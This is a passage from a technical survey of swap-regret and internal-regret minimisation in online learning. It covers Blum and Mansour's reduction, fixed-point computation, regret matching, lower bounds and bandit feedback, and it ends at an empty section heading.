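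This version needs more complex base learners than the one with a common η, but its guarantee improves when play is concentrated on a few actions. If the master puts all but a negligible share of its probability on k actions, only k of the Lᵢ can be large. The sum of their square roots is then about √(kT), and the main term of the bound is of order √(kT log N).

A drawback of the scaling is that the losses passed to the base learners differ in size across learners and rounds. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, use the reduction for players who do not know their payoff range in advance. They found that this mismatch prevented them from directly applying standard techniques for unknown ranges, so they added a step that clips the payoffs a player observes based on those seen earlier.

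### The same algorithm as exponential weights over all functions

Khot and Ponnuswami note in *Minimizing Wide Range Regret with Time Selection Functions* that the exponential-time version of the pair method, which uses all Nᴺ functions as experts, has a swap-regret bound of the same order as that of Blum and Mansour's algorithm. When both methods use exponential weights, they also play the same distribution in every round.

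Before round t, let S(i, j) be the sum of p(i)ℓ(j) over all earlier rounds. This is the total loss that results from sending i's probability to j. A function F sends each action i to F(i), so its total loss is Σᵢ S(i, F(i)). With the exponential form of the update, its weight is

exp(−η Σᵢ S(i, F(i))) = u(1, F(1)) × u(2, F(2)) × … × u(N, F(N))

where u(i, j) = exp(−ηS(i, j)).

Two actions are enough to see what follows. There are four functions, and their weights are:

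| Function | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 1 | 2 | u(1,1) u(2,2) |
| Exchange them | 2 | 1 | u(1,2) u(2,1) |
| Send both to 1 | 1 | 1 | u(1,1) u(2,1) |
| Send both to 2 | 2 | 2 | u(1,2) u(2,2) |

The four weights add up to [u(1,1) + u(1,2)] × [u(2,1) + u(2,2)]. The two functions that send action 1 to action 2 have a combined weight of u(1,2) × [u(2,1) + u(2,2)]. When the learner divides the second expression by the first, the bracket for action 2 cancels, leaving

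Q(1, 2) = u(1,2) / [u(1,1) + u(1,2)]

With N actions, the brackets for all the other actions cancel in the same way, and Q(i, j) is u(i, j) divided by the sum of u(i, k) over all k. Exponential weights gives action j this probability after receiving the losses p(i)ℓ, which Blum and Mansour's master sends to base learner i.

The two algorithms therefore play the same distribution in every round. At the start, every function has the same weight, every row is uniform, and both algorithms play the same distribution. If they have played the same distributions so far, they have the same table S and so the same matrix Q. All the entries of Q are positive, so it has a unique stationary distribution, which both algorithms play next.

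Polynomial time is possible because the sum over Nᴺ functions in the definition of the matrix Q factorises into N sums of N terms each. The regret bounds match for the same reason. Exponential weights with Nᴺ experts has a term ln(Nᴺ)/η in its bound, and N base learners with N actions each contribute N terms of (ln N)/η, so both bounds contain (N ln N)/η.

The identity holds only if every row uses the exponential update with the same learning rate. With other base learners, or learning rates that differ between rows, Blum and Mansour's theorem still bounds the swap regret, but the master no longer reproduces exponential weights over the functions.

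The factorisation also holds for some unequal starting weights, and Hait and colleagues use this to improve the guarantee for simple functions. Suppose base learner i starts with weight 1 − 1/N on action i and divides the rest equally among the other actions. The starting weight of a function is the product of the starting weights in its rows, so functions that change few actions start with more weight. In the regret bound, the logarithm of one over this starting weight replaces N ln N. For a function that changes k actions, this logarithm is at most 1 + 2k ln N, so with a suitable η the regret against that function is of order √(kT log N). For k = 1, this is the same order as the internal-regret bound of the pair method.

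No single learning rate suits every k. Hait and colleagues therefore run many copies of the reduction with different learning rates and starting weights, including some that favour sending all actions to the same action, and combine them with another exponential-weights algorithm. This algorithm must average the copies' matrices before computing a stationary distribution, because the average of the copies' own stationary distributions need not be a fixed point of the averaged matrix. The resulting algorithm simultaneously has external and internal regret of order √(T log N) and swap regret of order √(TN log N), and each round still takes polynomial time.

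### Regret over selected rounds

Blum and Mansour also extend their method to regret over selected rounds. A time-selection function gives each round a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies that round's contribution to the regret. In their example, a driver chooses a route to work each day. One function could select Mondays and another rainy days, and the driver would want low regret on each of these sets of days as well as over the whole year.

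For M time-selection functions and K rules for replacing actions, Blum and Mansour keep a weight for every combination of an action, a time-selection function and a rule, and again play a fixed point. Their regret for every pair of a time-selection function and a rule is of order at most √(TN log(MK)). Khot and Ponnuswami remove the factor N and obtain a bound of order √(T log(MK)) by returning to Stoltz and Lugosi's design, with one base learner whose experts are these pairs. Their running time is polynomial in the number of pairs, so the improvement is useful when the list of rules is short. For swap regret the list contains all Nᴺ functions, and they point out that Blum and Mansour's approach is then more efficient and has regret of the same order.

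### How the two reductions compare

Both reductions turn external-regret algorithms into algorithms with stronger regret guarantees, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that both must compute the stationary distribution of a Markov chain in every round. They also store a similar number of weights, N(N−1) for the pair method and N² for Blum and Mansour's. They differ in how they group these weights. The pair method weighs all the pairs against one another, so its guarantee covers the best single replacement. Blum and Mansour's reduction compares replacements separately for each action, which extends the guarantee to the best replacement for every action at once.

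Blum and Mansour's bound on swap regret is smaller than the pair method's by a factor of order √N. For internal regret, the pair method's bound is smaller by the same factor, because Blum and Mansour's proof bounds internal regret only through swap regret.

The reductions also differ in that Stoltz and Lugosi's allows convex losses and Blum and Mansour's allows only linear ones. The pair method assigns each expert the loss of a complete modified distribution, while Blum and Mansour's base learners compare single actions. Summing the base learners' guarantees bounds the master's loss by the average loss of the replacement actions, weighted by pₜ, plus regret. This average equals the modified distribution's loss when losses are linear but can exceed it when they are convex, so the guarantee may then be too weak.

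The gap can be large in the portfolio problem. In the earlier example with two stocks, rebalancing gains 12.5 per cent over two periods although neither stock grows. A guarantee based on the average of the two stocks' logarithmic growth rates would compare the investor with zero growth. Convex losses also break the factorisation, because the loss of a modified distribution is no longer a sum with one term for each action. The method with all Nᴺ functions keeps its regret bound, but the shortcut that makes it run in polynomial time no longer works.

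The table gives the bounds for losses between 0 and 1, with the exponential form of exponential weights as the base learner.

| | Stoltz and Lugosi, pairs | Stoltz and Lugosi, all functions | Blum and Mansour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of base learners | 1 | 1 | N |
| Options for each base learner | N(N−1) pairs | Nᴺ functions | N actions |
| Regret controlled directly | Internal | Swap | Swap |
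| Bound on internal regret | √(T ln N) | √(TN ln N / 2) | √(TN ln N / 2) |
| Bound on swap regret | N√(T ln N) | √(TN ln N / 2) | √(TN ln N / 2) |
| Rounds for average swap regret of 0.1 with 100 actions | 4.6 million | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Computing time per round | Polynomial in N | Exponential in N if done directly | Polynomial in N |
| Losses allowed | Convex | Convex | Linear |

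## Computing the fixed point in every round

In every round, both reductions must find a distribution p with p = pQ, where the base learners' current weights determine the matrix Q. This step usually dominates the computing time, because solving the equation exactly takes about N³ operations for N actions, while updating the weights takes on the order of N².

### The general template

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008) set out the template behind both reductions in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*. The player picks a strategy x from a convex set, and Φ is a set of maps from this set to itself. Each round has four steps:

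1. A base learner whose options are the maps in Φ proposes a map φₜ.
2. The player finds a strategy xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ.
3. The player plays xₜ and sees the loss function ℓₜ.
4. The player tells the base learner that each map φ had loss ℓₜ(φ(xₜ)).

Let R be a bound on the base learner's external regret. Then, for every map φ in Φ,

Σₜ ℓₜ(φₜ(xₜ)) ≤ Σₜ ℓₜ(φ(xₜ)) + R

Because xₜ is a fixed point of φₜ, the left side is Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ), the player's total loss. The player's Φ-regret is therefore at most R. The fixed point is used here only to make the player's loss equal to the loss of the proposed map.

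Stoltz and Lugosi's reduction is the case where Φ contains the pair maps i→j and their weighted averages. In Blum and Mansour's, Φ contains every N×N matrix whose rows are probability distributions.

The template's running time depends on how the base learner represents Φ. Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale's algorithm, developed at about the same time, keeps one weight for each corner of Φ. For swap regret, Φ is a set of matrices and its corners are the Nᴺ functions from actions to actions, so their algorithm would take exponential time. Gordon and colleagues work directly with the N² matrix entries.

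They also note that a learner can extend Blum and Mansour's reduction from linear to convex losses by replacing each loss with a linear lower bound. After playing pₜ, the master sends the base learners the gradient of the loss at pₜ in place of a loss vector. A convex function lies above its tangent, so the regret measured with the gradients is at least the true regret. The regret bound grows with the size of the gradients, which can be a problem in portfolio selection, where the logarithmic loss becomes very steep when a portfolio loses nearly all its value.

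### Existence, exact solution and errors

Suppose the learner plays a distribution p that only approximately satisfies p = pQ. Let the error δ be the sum of p − pQ over the actions where p is larger. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the learner's loss exceeds that of pQ by at most δ. The proof above still holds with an extra δ in each round, so the average regret rises by at most δ. For example, in the worked round for the pair method, playing each action with probability 1/3 had an error of about 0.033 and added 0.017 to the learner's loss.

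The same measure of error gives a short proof that a stationary distribution exists. For any distribution x, multiplying the average of the L distributions x, xQ, xQ², …, xQᴸ⁻¹ by Q replaces the term x with xQᴸ and leaves the other terms in place. The average therefore changes by (xQᴸ − x)/L, so its error is at most 1/L. The set of all distributions is closed and bounded, so as L grows, some subsequence of these averages converges to a distribution. The error is continuous, so this limit has zero error and is stationary.

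A learner can find a stationary distribution exactly by solving p = pQ as a system of N linear equations. One equation is redundant because each row of Q sums to 1, so the learner replaces it with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Gaussian elimination then takes on the order of N³ operations. Fast matrix multiplication reduces the exponent to about 2.37, but the algorithms that achieve this are impractical. The Markov chain tree theorem also gives an explicit formula for p, which is mainly used in proofs.

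The proof needs only an approximate fixed point. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of 1/√t in round t. These errors add up to at most 2√T over T rounds, which is no more than the order of the regret.

### Low regret implies approximate fixed points

All the algorithms so far rely on fixed points, and Hazan and Kale prove in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms* (2007) that this is necessary. For a finite set Φ of continuous maps, an efficient algorithm for minimising Φ-regret exists if and only if there is an efficient algorithm for approximating fixed points of the maps in Φ and of their weighted averages. The template turns a fixed-point solver into an algorithm for minimising Φ-regret. For the converse, Hazan and Kale turn a low-regret learner into a fixed-point solver by choosing its losses.

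In a normal-form game, a learner with low swap regret can be used to find an approximate fixed point of a matrix Q, meaning a distribution with error at most ε. The learner runs until it plays a distribution pₜ with a small enough error. In each round before that, every action with more probability under pₜ than under pₜQ gets loss 1 and the others get loss 0, so playing pₜQ would have reduced the learner's loss by more than ε. After T such rounds, the swap regret exceeds εT. But Blum and Mansour's algorithm has swap regret of at most √(TN ln N / 2), so it must play an approximate fixed point within about N ln N / (2ε²) rounds. This is a slow way to find fixed points, since averaging about 1/ε iterates gives the same accuracy, but it shows that any algorithm with such a guarantee has to produce approximate fixed points along the way.

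The result assumes that the regret guarantee holds even if an adversary sees pₜ before choosing the losses. It also assumes that the learner commits to a single strategy in the convex set, as Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*. A learner that may output a probability distribution over strategies only has to satisfy a weaker condition. The distinction matters for nonlinear maps, whose fixed points can be PPAD-hard to compute, but not in a normal-form game, where the maps are linear and a random choice among several distributions has the same expected effect as playing their average.

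The equivalence concerns polynomial time, so it does not rule out large reductions in computation within that limit. A learner can accept approximate fixed points or spread the work of finding them over many rounds.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell designed regret matching partly to avoid solving for a stationary distribution. After playing action j, a player calculates for each alternative k how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had played k every time it played j. Let R(j, k) be this gain, or zero if there is none. In the next round, the player switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough that the probability of repeating j is always positive.

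These switching probabilities form the transition matrix of a Markov chain. Each round, the player takes one random step in the chain instead of drawing an action from its stationary distribution. The player needs to update only the row for the action just played, so the computation per round is linear in N.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* uses a coordination game to show that the chance of repeating an action is essential. Two players each choose between two actions and want to match. If they start on different actions and always switch when the alternative looks better, both switch at once and never match. If each has some chance of repeating their action, eventually one will switch while the other stays, and they will match.

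When every player uses regret matching, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. But the procedure does not guarantee a player vanishing regret against an opponent who knows the player is using it. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round an adversary assigns loss 1 to the action the player chose in the previous round and loss 0 to the other. If the player's regrets tended to zero, the player would almost never switch actions and would lose 1 in nearly every round. Swapping the two actions in every round would have avoided nearly all of this loss, so the regrets could not have tended to zero.

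Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge this weakness. For play against sophisticated opponents, they recommend the version that draws each action from the stationary distribution. Its average regrets go to zero whatever the other players do, and their expected size after t rounds is of order 1/√t. However, this version requires solving the linear system in every round.

### One step of the chain per round

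The weakness of regret matching comes from its memory of the last action. An opponent who has seen that action can predict the next one better than chance. Greenwald, Li and Schudy therefore keep a distribution in memory instead. Their *More Efficient Internal-Regret-Minimizing Algorithms* (2008) builds on an earlier proposal by Peyton Young, who did not analyse it rigorously. In each round the learner forms a matrix Pₜ as a weighted average of the N(N−1) pair maps, with weights proportional to the positive regrets. It then sets its next distribution to

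qₜ₊₁ = qₜPₜ

This is one step of power iteration, the standard method of approximating a stationary distribution by repeated multiplication. The step takes N² operations. Knowing the past actions no longer helps an opponent who knows the distribution to predict the next action.

A single step would normally approximate the fixed point poorly, but it works here because cumulative regrets change slowly. The matrices of the last w rounds are therefore nearly the same, and the learner has in effect taken w steps with one matrix. Greenwald and colleagues prove that, for matrices of this kind, one further step changes the distribution by only about 1/√w. A larger w reduces this error but lets the matrices differ more. Balancing the two effects at w = t^(2/5) gives an average internal regret of order √N · t^(−1/10), even against an adaptive adversary.

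This rate is much slower than the √(N/t) that the same authors cite for a standard algorithm with exact fixed points. Ignoring constants, getting the bound down to 0.1 with 100 actions would take 10²⁰ rounds instead of 10,000. In their experiments, which ran for up to 10,000 rounds on a game devised by Lloyd Shapley, regret was much lower than the bound. Over 50 repetitions, power iteration had lower regret than regret matching. The theoretical rate may be pessimistic, though one small game is limited evidence.

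The proof does not extend to every set of maps. Greenwald and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions and a single map that exchanges them. The fixed point plays each action half the time, but power iteration starting from (0.9, 0.1) alternates between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and an adversary can exploit the pattern. The pair maps avoid this because each leaves all but one action in place, so the chain mostly stays where it is. Blum and Mansour's matrices need not have this property. Greenwald and colleagues conjecture that power iteration would also work with their reduction but do not prove it.

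### Spreading one solution over many rounds

Greenwald and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the exact solution but computes it less often. One thread of the program plays the game using the latest fixed point available. A second thread takes the current regrets, solves for a new fixed point over the next m rounds, and hands it to the first. The fixed point in use is never based on regrets more than 2m − 1 rounds old. The average internal regret after t rounds is at most

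√((N − 1)(4m − 3)/t)

Their example is a player who makes one move per minute, has just enough time to compute a fixed point for each move, and needs a day of play to bring regret below some target. The game then speeds up to one move per second. The player still computes one fixed point per minute, so m = 60, and reaching the same target now takes 4 × 60 − 3 = 237 times as many rounds. Each round is one-sixtieth as long, so the player needs just under four days.

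With m = N, the two-thread method needs computation of order N² per round, the same as power iteration, and its regret is of order N/√t. Ignoring constants, this bound is better than the one for power iteration once t exceeds N^(5/4), or about 320 rounds for 100 actions. In the experiments, however, power iteration beat the two-thread method with m = 10. The two-thread method's regret was about six times that of the standard algorithm, close to the factor of √37 in the theory.

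Spreading the work does not reduce the total, because each solution takes as many operations as before, and for large m the player needs about four times as many solutions to reach a given regret. The method is useful when each move must be made quickly, but it doesn't help to compute an equilibrium in as few operations as possible.

### Averaging the iterates

Power iteration fails on the map that swaps two actions because it plays only the latest distribution, which can alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average of these two is (0.5, 0.5), the exact fixed point. Zhang and colleagues turn this averaging into a general method. For a map φ, they look for what they call an approximate fixed point in expectation, a probability distribution over strategies x under which the expected value of φ(x) is close to the expected value of x. It can replace the exact fixed point in the template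 because the player's expected loss depends only on the expected strategy when losses are linear.

To find one, the player starts from any strategy x₁, computes x₂ = φ(x₁), x₃ = φ(x₂) and so on up to x_L, and picks one of the L strategies at random. The differences between successive strategies telescope:

(1/L) [(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (φ(x_L) − x_L)] = (1/L) [φ(x_L) − x₁]

The error is of order 1/L for any map, linear or not. (In a sequential game, where φ acts on pure strategies, the player also needs a rule for turning an average strategy back into a distribution over pure ones.)

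In a normal-form game, this method computes the average of x, xQ, …, xQᴸ⁻¹ from the existence proof, with an error of at most 1/L. The learner can play the average itself, so the method gives an ordinary approximate fixed point. Each multiplication by Q takes N² operations, so each round takes LN².

The bound of 1/L holds for every matrix, including those whose iterates converge slowly or not at all, because the learner only needs a distribution that one step of the chain hardly changes, and this need not be near the stationary distribution. For example, a two-action chain that leaves each action with probability 0.001 has stationary distribution (0.5, 0.5), but (1, 0) already has an error of only 0.001. By contrast, a 2017 algorithm by Cohen and colleagues finds stationary distributions in almost quadratic time, but its running time also depends on the chain's condition number, and Zhang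 and colleagues say it is unclear how to bound this number for the chains in the reduction.

Averaging can also be slower than necessary. In the worked round for Blum and Mansour's reduction, the rows of Q were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Starting from (1, 0, 0), the average of the first four distributions is (0.604, 0.269, 0.127), with an error of 0.16. The fifth distribution alone is about (0.350, 0.396, 0.254), with an error of 0.013. The average still gives weight to the arbitrary starting point, while the later iterates barely depend on it. A learner could check the error of each iterate without increasing the order of magnitude of the computation, and stop early when the chain converges quickly.

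### Running times for correlated equilibrium

The regret of the base learners and the error of the fixed point both count towards the target ε. With Blum and Mansour's reduction, the average swap regret is at most √(N ln N / (2T)) + 1/L. For a target of 0.1, the total work is smallest at about L = 30. The fixed-point error is then a third of the target, so the reduction needs 2.25 times as many rounds as it would with exact fixed points. The table compares the approximate work for the fixed points alone, counting N³ operations for an exact solution and LN² for an average.

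| Actions | Method | Rounds | Operations per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exact | 23,000 | 1 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | Average, L = 30 | 52,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | Exact | 345,000 | 1 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | Average, L = 30 | 777,000 | 30 million | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The saving is small for 100 actions but about fifteenfold for 1,000. Since L must be of order 1/ε, averaging loses its advantage over an exact solution when ε falls to the order of 1/N.

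Zhang and colleagues use the method to compute an ε-correlated equilibrium by simulating all the players. Suppose that there are n players with at most N actions each, and that calculating every player's expected payoff for every action takes time E. The total running time is of order

(N log N / ε²) × (E + nN²/ε)

The first factor is the number of rounds. The second is the work per round, in which each of the n players multiplies by an N×N matrix about 1/ε times.

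Zhang and colleagues believe this is the fastest known algorithm for moderate precision, with ε between about 1/√N and 1/log N, when E does not dominate the running time. The lower limit comes from a comparison with an optimistic variant of exponential weights, which needs only about N/ε rounds when every player uses it but must compute the fixed point exactly in each round. Ignoring logarithms and the number of players, the total running time is N³/ε³ for this algorithm and N⁴/ε for the optimistic variant, and the two are equal at ε = 1/√N. For 1,000 actions, the range is roughly 0.03 to 0.14. If fast matrix multiplication were practical, the lower limit would rise to about N^(−0.19), and the range would be empty for 1,000 actions.

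For very high precision, the alternative is the "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm, which computes an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. However, its proven iteration bound is large, at n⁶N¹² in one published analysis.

When ε is larger than 1/log N, a different reduction does better. Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) avoid the Markov chain and play a uniform mixture of the distributions that several copies of exponential weights output. This takes order N operations per round on average and at most about N/ε in any round. The number of rounds grows very quickly as ε shrinks, so the method suits only coarse approximations. Zhang and colleagues observe that this method can also be understood as computing fixed points in expectation.

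The table below compares the per-round costs and guarantees, leaving out constant factors. Regret is the average per round after t rounds.

| Method | Operations per round | Regret | Type | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour, exact solution | N³ | √(N log N / t) | Swap | Adaptive |
| Blum and Mansour, average of L iterates | LN² | √(N log N / t) + 1/L | Swap | Adaptive |
| Regret matching | N | √N · t^(−1/10) | Internal | Oblivious |
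| Power iteration | N² | √N · t^(−1/10) | Internal | Adaptive |
| One solution per m rounds, m ≤ N | N³/m | √(Nm/t) | Internal | Adaptive |

No faster general method for moderate precision on ordinary computers appears to have been published since. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025) addresses the same problem for normal-form games, but its algorithms require a quantum computer.

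In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed point with the solution to a two-player zero-sum game. In each round, the learner builds this game from the history of play, solves it against an imaginary opponent who chooses the losses, and plays its own strategy from the solution. The method is aimed at general convex strategy sets, where choosing among the linear maps is computationally hard, and its linear swap regret is of order d√T. On the probability simplex, where d is N, Blum and Mansour's bound of order √(TN log N) is smaller, so their reduction still has the better regret guarantee for normal-form games.

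## How small swap regret can be made, with full and with bandit feedback

Finding fixed points faster reduces the computation in each round but not the number of rounds. Blum and Mansour's reduction needs N times as many rounds to reach low swap regret as exponential weights needs to reach low external regret, and lower bounds show that this factor of N is unavoidable when the target ε is small. With bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it played, the best known algorithms need on the order of N²/ε² rounds, and nobody has shown whether that many are necessary.

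### Why coin tosses are not enough

The usual lower bound for external regret comes from setting each action's loss in each round to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, while the best of the N actions in hindsight has an expected loss that is lower by order √(T log N).

The same losses do not force a larger swap regret, because the learner can play one action throughout. A function F then has only that action to replace, so swap regret equals external regret. Gerchinovitz (2011), in *Prédiction de suites individuelles et cadre statistique classique*, extends this to any losses drawn independently from the same distribution in every round. Even without knowing the distribution, the learner can keep its swap regret to order √(T log N) by choosing the action with the lowest average loss so far and updating this choice only when the number of rounds has doubled.

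Switching between actions can increase swap regret even when it reduces the learner's loss. In an example by Blum and Mansour, the losses are again coin tosses, but each action in turn has a slightly lower chance of a loss, by 1/T, for T/N rounds. The policy with the lowest expected loss always plays the action that currently has this advantage. In each period, however, some other action does better by luck, and replacing the chosen action with it would have saved an amount of order √((T/N) log N). Over N periods, this adds up to order √(TN log N). If the learner stayed with one action, its expected total loss would be less than 1 higher, and its swap regret would be only of order √(T log N).

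An adversary that wants to cause large swap regret therefore has to make the learner use many actions.

### An adversary that blocks overused actions

Blum and Mansour's adversary does this by penalising actions that the learner plays too often. In each round, it gives each action in the first half of the action set a loss of 0 or 1 by coin toss, and each action in the second half a loss of 1/2. Once the learner has played an action 8T/N times, the adversary blocks it by giving it loss 1 in all later rounds. At most N/8 actions can reach this limit. The learner then has two options, and both lead to large regret.

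Suppose first that the learner spends at least a quarter of the rounds, on average, on blocked actions. The loss is 1 in each of these rounds and averages 1/2 in the others, so the expected total loss is at least 5T/8. But at least one action in the second half is never blocked, and its total loss is T/2. The learner's external regret is therefore at least T/8, and so is its swap regret.

Otherwise, the learner spends more than three quarters of the rounds on unblocked actions. No action can account for more than 8T/N of these rounds, so the learner must spread its play. On average, at least N/16 actions each get T/(4N) rounds or more. Take one of these actions, i, and suppose that the learner played it nᵢ times. Over those rounds, the coin-toss actions have total losses that vary around nᵢ/2 by an amount of order √nᵢ. With high probability, more than N/8 of them have a total at least √nᵢ/5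 below nᵢ/2. Blocking can spoil at most N/8 actions, so at least one good replacement for i remains. Adding up the savings gives

(N/16) × (1/5) × √(T/(4N)) = √(TN)/160

The full theorem gives an expected swap regret of at least √(TN)/160 − 1 for every T between N and e^(N/288)/√N. The upper limit on T makes it unlikely that any action is left without a good replacement. It also restricts the theorem to games with more than about 3,500 actions, since for smaller N no T satisfies both limits.

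The theorem depends on two further conditions. The adversary is adaptive, because it counts the learner's past actions, and regret is measured on the actions the learner draws, whereas the definition of swap regret at the start used the distributions pₜ. This second condition can make a large difference. Suppose that a learner plays 100 actions uniformly at random for a million rounds, with losses set by fair coin tosses. Its swap regret measured on the distributions is about 1,250, because every action has the same best replacement. If regret is measured on the realised actions instead, each action is played in about 10,000 rounds and has its own best replacement, which by chance lowers the loss in those rounds by about 125, for a total swap regret of about 12,500.

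Blum and Mansour's upper bound still holds under this change of definition, up to a constant factor. For any fixed function F, the realised regret differs randomly from the regret on the distributions by an amount of order √T. Taking the maximum over all Nᴺ functions adds at most √(2TN ln N) in expectation, the same order as the original bound.

Blum and Mansour left open whether the lower bound also holds for the distributions themselves. Gerchinovitz proves that it does, even for losses fixed in advance. The proof divides the game into about N/2 periods and, in each period, gives only two actions small losses. The learner cannot tell quickly enough which of the two is better, so it incurs regret of order √(T/N) in each period, for a total of order √(TN). The theorem puts no upper limit on T but requires it to be at least about 0.014N⁵, or 136 million rounds for 100 actions. Its constant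 is also small. At N = 100, the best upper bound is about 150 times the lower bound, so the result establishes how regret grows with N and T but is little help in estimating how many rounds a particular game needs.

Later lower bounds cover much of the range T < N⁵. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* constructs an oblivious adversary that forces nearly the same regret, and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) gives a lower bound that extends to T somewhat below N.

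### The missing logarithm

A factor of √(log N) still separated the lower bound, √(TN), from the upper bound, √(TN log N), and Stoltz's thesis and a standard textbook listed this gap as an open problem. Ito (2020) closed it in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* by analysing the same adversary more carefully.

For each action i, the coin-toss action with the lowest total loss over the nᵢ rounds in which the learner played i has a total below nᵢ/2 by order √(nᵢ log N), but it may be blocked. Blum and Mansour allow for the worst case, in which the N/8 best replacements are all blocked. The next best has a total below nᵢ/2 by only order √nᵢ, so their bound lacks the logarithm.

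Ito shows that this worst case cannot occur for many actions at once. For most of the heavily used actions, even the replacement ranked √N-th saves at least √(nᵢ log N)/8. Such an action therefore keeps a good replacement unless its top √N replacements are all blocked. The rankings for different actions depend on different rounds, and so on independent coin tosses. With very high probability, no set of N/8 blocked actions contains the whole top √N for more than N/64 actions. That leaves at least N/32 heavily used actions with a good replacement, and the total saving is at least

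(N/32) × (1/8) × √(T log N/(4N)) = √(TN log N)/512

After allowing for the chance that the learner's play does not fit this pattern, Ito shows that the expected swap regret is at least √(TN log N)/2,048. This matches Blum and Mansour's upper bound up to a constant factor.

The theorem holds for T between 4N log N and N^(3/2)/(256 log N). Some lower limit is necessary, because swap regret cannot exceed T, and √(TN log N) is larger than T when T is below N log N. The upper limit comes from the proof. Because the learner's choices depend on earlier coin tosses, Ito proves the claim for every possible assignment of rounds to actions. There are up to Nᵀ of these, and when T is too large, their combined probability of failure is no longer small. Ito says a minor change to the proof extends the range to almost N², and conjectures that the upper limit is unnecessary.

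The theorem also assumes at least 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) actions, so it describes growth rates and does not apply directly to games of ordinary size. Like Blum and Mansour's bound, it concerns realised actions and an adaptive adversary. It therefore does not determine whether the logarithm is necessary when regret depends only on the distributions.

For internal regret, the upper and lower bounds also differed by a factor of √(ln N). The pair method guarantees regret of order √(T ln N), while the lower bound, from Stoltz's thesis, is of order √T. Gerchinovitz shows that √T is the exact order when the losses come from a fixed distribution. The learner achieves this by spreading its probability over all the nearly optimal actions, so replacing any single action can save only a small share of the total. Whether √T is also achievable for arbitrary losses was still open when Ito wrote.

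### Bandit feedback and the wrong sampling distribution

With bandit feedback, the driver in Blum and Mansour's earlier example learns only the travel time on the chosen route. The learner draws an action k from pₜ and sees only the loss of k.

With bandit feedback, external-regret algorithms must estimate the losses of the actions they didn't play. Exp3, a bandit version of exponential weights by Peter Auer and colleagues, works with gains, which are 1 minus the losses. It divides the observed gain by the probability of the action it played and records zero for all the others. If an action has probability 0.1 and a gain of 0.5, Exp3 records 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the expected estimate is 0.5, the true gain. But the noise in these estimates raises the bound on external regret from order √(T log N) to √(TN log N).

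Using Exp3 as the base learner in Blum and Mansour's reduction creates a problem. Base learner i is designed for feedback on an action drawn from its own distribution, row i of Qₜ, but the master draws the action from pₜ. A base learner might even receive feedback on an action it gave zero probability.

Blum and Mansour solve this by dividing the observed gain among the base learners. If the master plays k and receives gain b(k), base learner i gets

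gᵢ = b(k) × pₜ(i)Qₜ(i, k)/pₜ(k)

These shares add up to b(k), because the sum of pₜ(i)Qₜ(i, k) over i is pₜ(k) by the fixed-point equation. If the master had drawn its action in the two stages described earlier, the fraction in the formula would be the probability that base learner i was the one that chose k.

Base learner i then divides its share by its own probability Qₜ(i, k) to obtain an estimate Xᵢ(k), and sets its estimates for all other actions to zero. This cancels Qₜ(i, k), leaving Xᵢ(k) = pₜ(i)b(k)/pₜ(k). Since the master plays k with probability pₜ(k), the estimate has expected value pₜ(i)b(k), which is the scaled gain that base learner i would have received under full information.

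In the earlier worked round for this reduction, pₜ was (6/18, 7/18, 5/18), and the base learners gave action 2 probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. Action 2 had zero loss, so its gain is 1. If the master plays it, the division is as follows:

| Base learner | Share of the gain | Estimate for action 2 | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.257 | 6/7 | 6/18 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 1 | 7/18 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 5/7 | 5/18 |
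| Total | 1 | | 1 |

An ordinary bandit guarantee is not enough for the proof, because it assumes that the learner draws its own actions. Blum and Mansour require an inequality that holds for every sequence of played actions, however the master chose them. For every action r and a parameter γ between 0 and 1, base learner i must satisfy

Σₜ gᵢ ≥ (1 − γ) Σₜ Xᵢ(r) − (N ln N)/γ − (γ/N) Σₜ Σⱼ Xᵢ(j)

Auer and colleagues' analysis of Exp3 already contains this inequality as an intermediate step. Blum and Mansour use probability only after this step, when they take expectations and replace each estimate with the scaled gain. With a suitable γ, each base learner's regret is of order √(TN log N). Summing over the N learners gives a swap regret of order N√(TN log N), so an average swap regret of ε requires about N³ log N / ε² rounds.

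Stoltz's 2005 thesis gives a better bound, of order N√(T log N), but the algorithm takes exponential time. This bound was still the best known when *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) surveyed the subject.

Blum and Mansour's own inequality gives the same rate in polynomial time. Their proof chooses γ as if each base learner could gain up to 1 in every round. But base learner i's scaled gains for any action add up to at most nᵢ, the expected number of rounds in which the master plays i, and the nᵢ sum to T. If all the base learners use the same γ, adding up their inequalities bounds the swap regret by 2γT + (N² ln N)/γ. The best choice of γ makes this 2N√(2T ln N). The same argument improved the full-information bound from N√(T log N) to √(TN log N).

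### Ito's reduction

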